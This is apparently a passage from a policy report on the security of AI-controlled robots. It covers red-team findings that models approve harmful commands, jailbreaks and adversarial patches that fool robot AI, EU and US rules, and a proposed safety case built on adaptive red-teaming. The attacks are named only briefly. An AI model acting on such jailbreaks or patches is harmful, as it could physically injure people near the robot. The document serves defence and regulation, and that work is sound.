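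Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London would be stricter. They tested language models in everyday scenarios, such as helping someone in a kitchen. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, The Robot Report says, and the team called for immediate independent safety certification, like that in aviation or medicine. Existing standards barely cover humanoids in homes, so this would in practice hold back general-purpose robots that rely on such models until certifiers had standards to test them against.

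Hakki Sevil, a roboticist at the University of West Florida, comes closer to supporting staged deployment. Commenting on RoboPAIR in 2024, he said that human oversight is important wherever safety is crucial because models understand consequences poorly, according to Slashdot. He thought models with better awareness of their situation could be a long-term solution. A maker following staged deployment would start with supervision and narrow limits, then relax both as evidence accumulated. Choosing that evidence is difficult, since months without an incident reveal little about how a robot would fare under attack.

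Others are less worried. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most UK households small for now. In the clearest malicious takeover so far, attackers used Ecovacs vacuums to shout abuse, but no injuries were reported. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, argues in Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use* that robots improve through real-world use and that restrictions may hold back US innovation. Global Times is state-run and Xiang's industry sells robots, but he is right that makers learn from deployment. Delaying deployment also hurts people who need help at home and can't get it.

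Much of the disagreement is about how likely a large attack is. Suppose that 10,000 home robots prevent 20 serious injuries a year, for example by lifting heavy things. Suppose also that a fleet-wide attack would seriously injure someone in one home in 20, or 500 people in total. The robots then prevent more injuries than they cause only if the yearly chance of such an attack is below

$$q^{*} = \frac{B}{n\,h} = \frac{20}{10{,}000 \times 0.05} = 4\%$$

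*B* is the number of injuries prevented per year, *n* the number of robots the attack reaches, and *h* the number of injuries per robot reached. These figures are made up, but the threshold shows why a clean record can't settle the argument, since one clean year is likely whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 10%.

Limiting the damage can make the answer depend less on that chance. If the maker splits the fleet into ten groups with separate keys and servers, and the attacker gets into only one, the attack injures 50 people and the threshold rises to 40%. Separate keys wouldn't help against a jailbreak that works on the model all ten groups share.

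### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the main European rules for robots as machines and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must record changes to its software, whether legitimate or not.

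Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks call for it. On a plain reading, this covers a VLA, and researchers have published enough attacks to make a printed patch foreseeable. But where the state of the art does not allow makers to meet an objective, the Regulation requires them only to get as close as possible. A maker could argue that nobody yet knows how to make a VLA reliably resist patches.

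The Regulation excludes motor vehicles, machines specially designed for military or police use, and many household appliances. It therefore does not cover robotaxis or robot dogs specially designed for the military. It probably covers an ordinary robot dog that a police force buys. It may also cover a home humanoid, depending on whether the authorities treat the robot as a household appliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including those for the home. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the Act applies in full (Nemko, *EU Machinery Regulation*), makers must also design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least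 five years. These duties are better suited to flaws like a shared Bluetooth key than to a model that follows instructions on a poster, because the model's flaw may have no patch.

Article 15 of the AI Act, the article that deals most directly with adversarial robustness, requires high-risk AI systems to resist manipulation, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in many regulated products.

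Most robots fall into neither group. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, excludes AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare makers a second conformity assessment. For cars, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

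The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system qualifies only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Building it into a regulated product isn't enough. If a maker says that a humanoid's VLA is for washing dishes and that separate hardware handles safety, the VLA might escape even the 2028 requirements, even though it is the part an attacker would try to fool.

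### Restrictions based on where a robot was made

The US has concentrated on foreign robots. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before sale, added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of security risks. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) cites a finding by a group the White House convened that hostile actors could take control of the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* describes the category as mobile machines, including humanoids and four-legged robots, so it excludes fixed factory arms.

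The ban covers only new models. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) explains that shops can keep selling models it has already authorised, that owners can keep theirs, and that the ban doesn't affect federal purchases. The ban mainly affects China, which has about 85% of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. But Ma (2026) reports in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that Unitree says its main existing products remain authorised. The ban also doesn't address flaws in American robots such as the Vision 60.

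Foreign makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* says that applicants must describe their ownership, supply chains and manufacturing, and submit a plan to move production to the US. It mentions no requirement to test the robots against attack. The first two exemptions, in September 2026, went to a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers and an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more by late October.

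An origin rule can address the threat of a maker selling a sound robot and later sending it a malicious update, which testing before sale can't. But authorised foreign robots may keep receiving updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Owners need those updates for repairs, but a maker could still use them to send malicious code. Repairs that need new hardware are harder, and the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot only in November, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

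Congress has considered going further. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July that would ban the military from using Chinese robots. A separate Senate bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from foreign adversaries, with some exceptions (Fox News, *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*). Michael Robbins heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles and, like Xiang, speaks for an industry with money at stake. He urged lawmakers to act before Chinese robots spread as Chinese drones did, according to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (IANS, 2026).

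Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rule is older than today's humanoids but appears to cover connected robots such as the G1. Early reports can help the ministry press for repairs. The Chinese state could also learn from them how to break into foreign-owned robots, which is close to what US officials fear.

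### Whether the rules require a determined attacker

None of these rules explicitly requires testers to attack a complete robot, study its defences and adapt their attacks. The Machinery Regulation describes the result makers must achieve. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points to standards for the method, such as EN 50742, which covers protecting machinery against corruption. That standard was still under development when Nemko described it.

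The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but this testing covers only the model, not the robot that another company builds around it. A UN regulation requires carmakers to test their security measures before approval, but doesn't specify that testers must adapt their attacks to those measures.

A robot maker might therefore satisfy the wording by testing against a fixed list of old attacks. Many of the language-model defences described earlier did well on such tests before adaptive attackers broke them.

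### What a safety case should contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. To cover adversarial attacks, it would have to specify the robot and its software version, the people the robot will work near, and the attackers it should withstand. The table suggests what else the safety case needs.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could check it |
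|---|---|---|
| The AI withstands a stated amount of effort | Attacks on the real robot by people who know its defences and adapt | An outside red team |
| A fooled AI can't cause serious injury | Tests in which the testers replace the AI's commands with the worst ones they can find | A machinery-safety certifier |
| An intruder can't reach the safety functions | A break-in test that starts with root access to the main computer | A security laboratory |
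| One break-in can't spread to the whole fleet | A list of shared keys, servers and models, and a timed drill in cutting off the fleet | A regulator or insurer |
| The maker can repair flaws quickly | Past repair times and a guaranteed period of updates | The buyer or a regulator |
| The robot remains useful | Results on ordinary tasks with every safeguard on | The same red team |

A safety case for a home robot should reasonably cover, at a minimum, the seven categories of danger used by Chen and colleagues (food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical). They derived these from the standard for personal care robots and a Google DeepMind report. Anyone relying on speed and force limits to argue that a robot is safe would have to show what else prevents these dangers.

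The red team should spend at least as much effort as the attacker named in the claim. Laflamme needed about three months to break into the G1, so a two-week test couldn't support a claim that a humanoid withstands someone like him. If a three-month test by four people cost, say, $300,000, it would add $30 to the price of each robot in a fleet of 10,000 but $3,000 in a fleet of 100. Small makers that use the same model and body could share some of the cost.

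The evidence also goes out of date, because a new version of the model may respond differently to every attack in the file. The maker would have to repeat the strongest attacks before each release and give the testers time to look for new ones. The testers also need the right to publish their findings once the maker has had time to fix the flaws. Otherwise buyers could remain unaware of them, like the owners of the unnamed car that missed stop signs.

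In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies already check some kinds of machinery before sale, including machines in which a self-learning system performs a safety function. They know about brakes and light curtains, but probably few of them could design an adversarial patch. Robots seem to have no public body equivalent to the UK AI Security Institute. Machinery inspectors and red teams would have to work together, and they would need access to the model and its safeguards, which makers don't usually give outsiders.

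A police force or hospital can refuse to buy a robot without seeing the safety case, and a city or state that licenses robotaxis can require one before granting a licence. A family buying a humanoid can't hire a red team to test it, so a regulator would have to require the test before the robot goes on sale.
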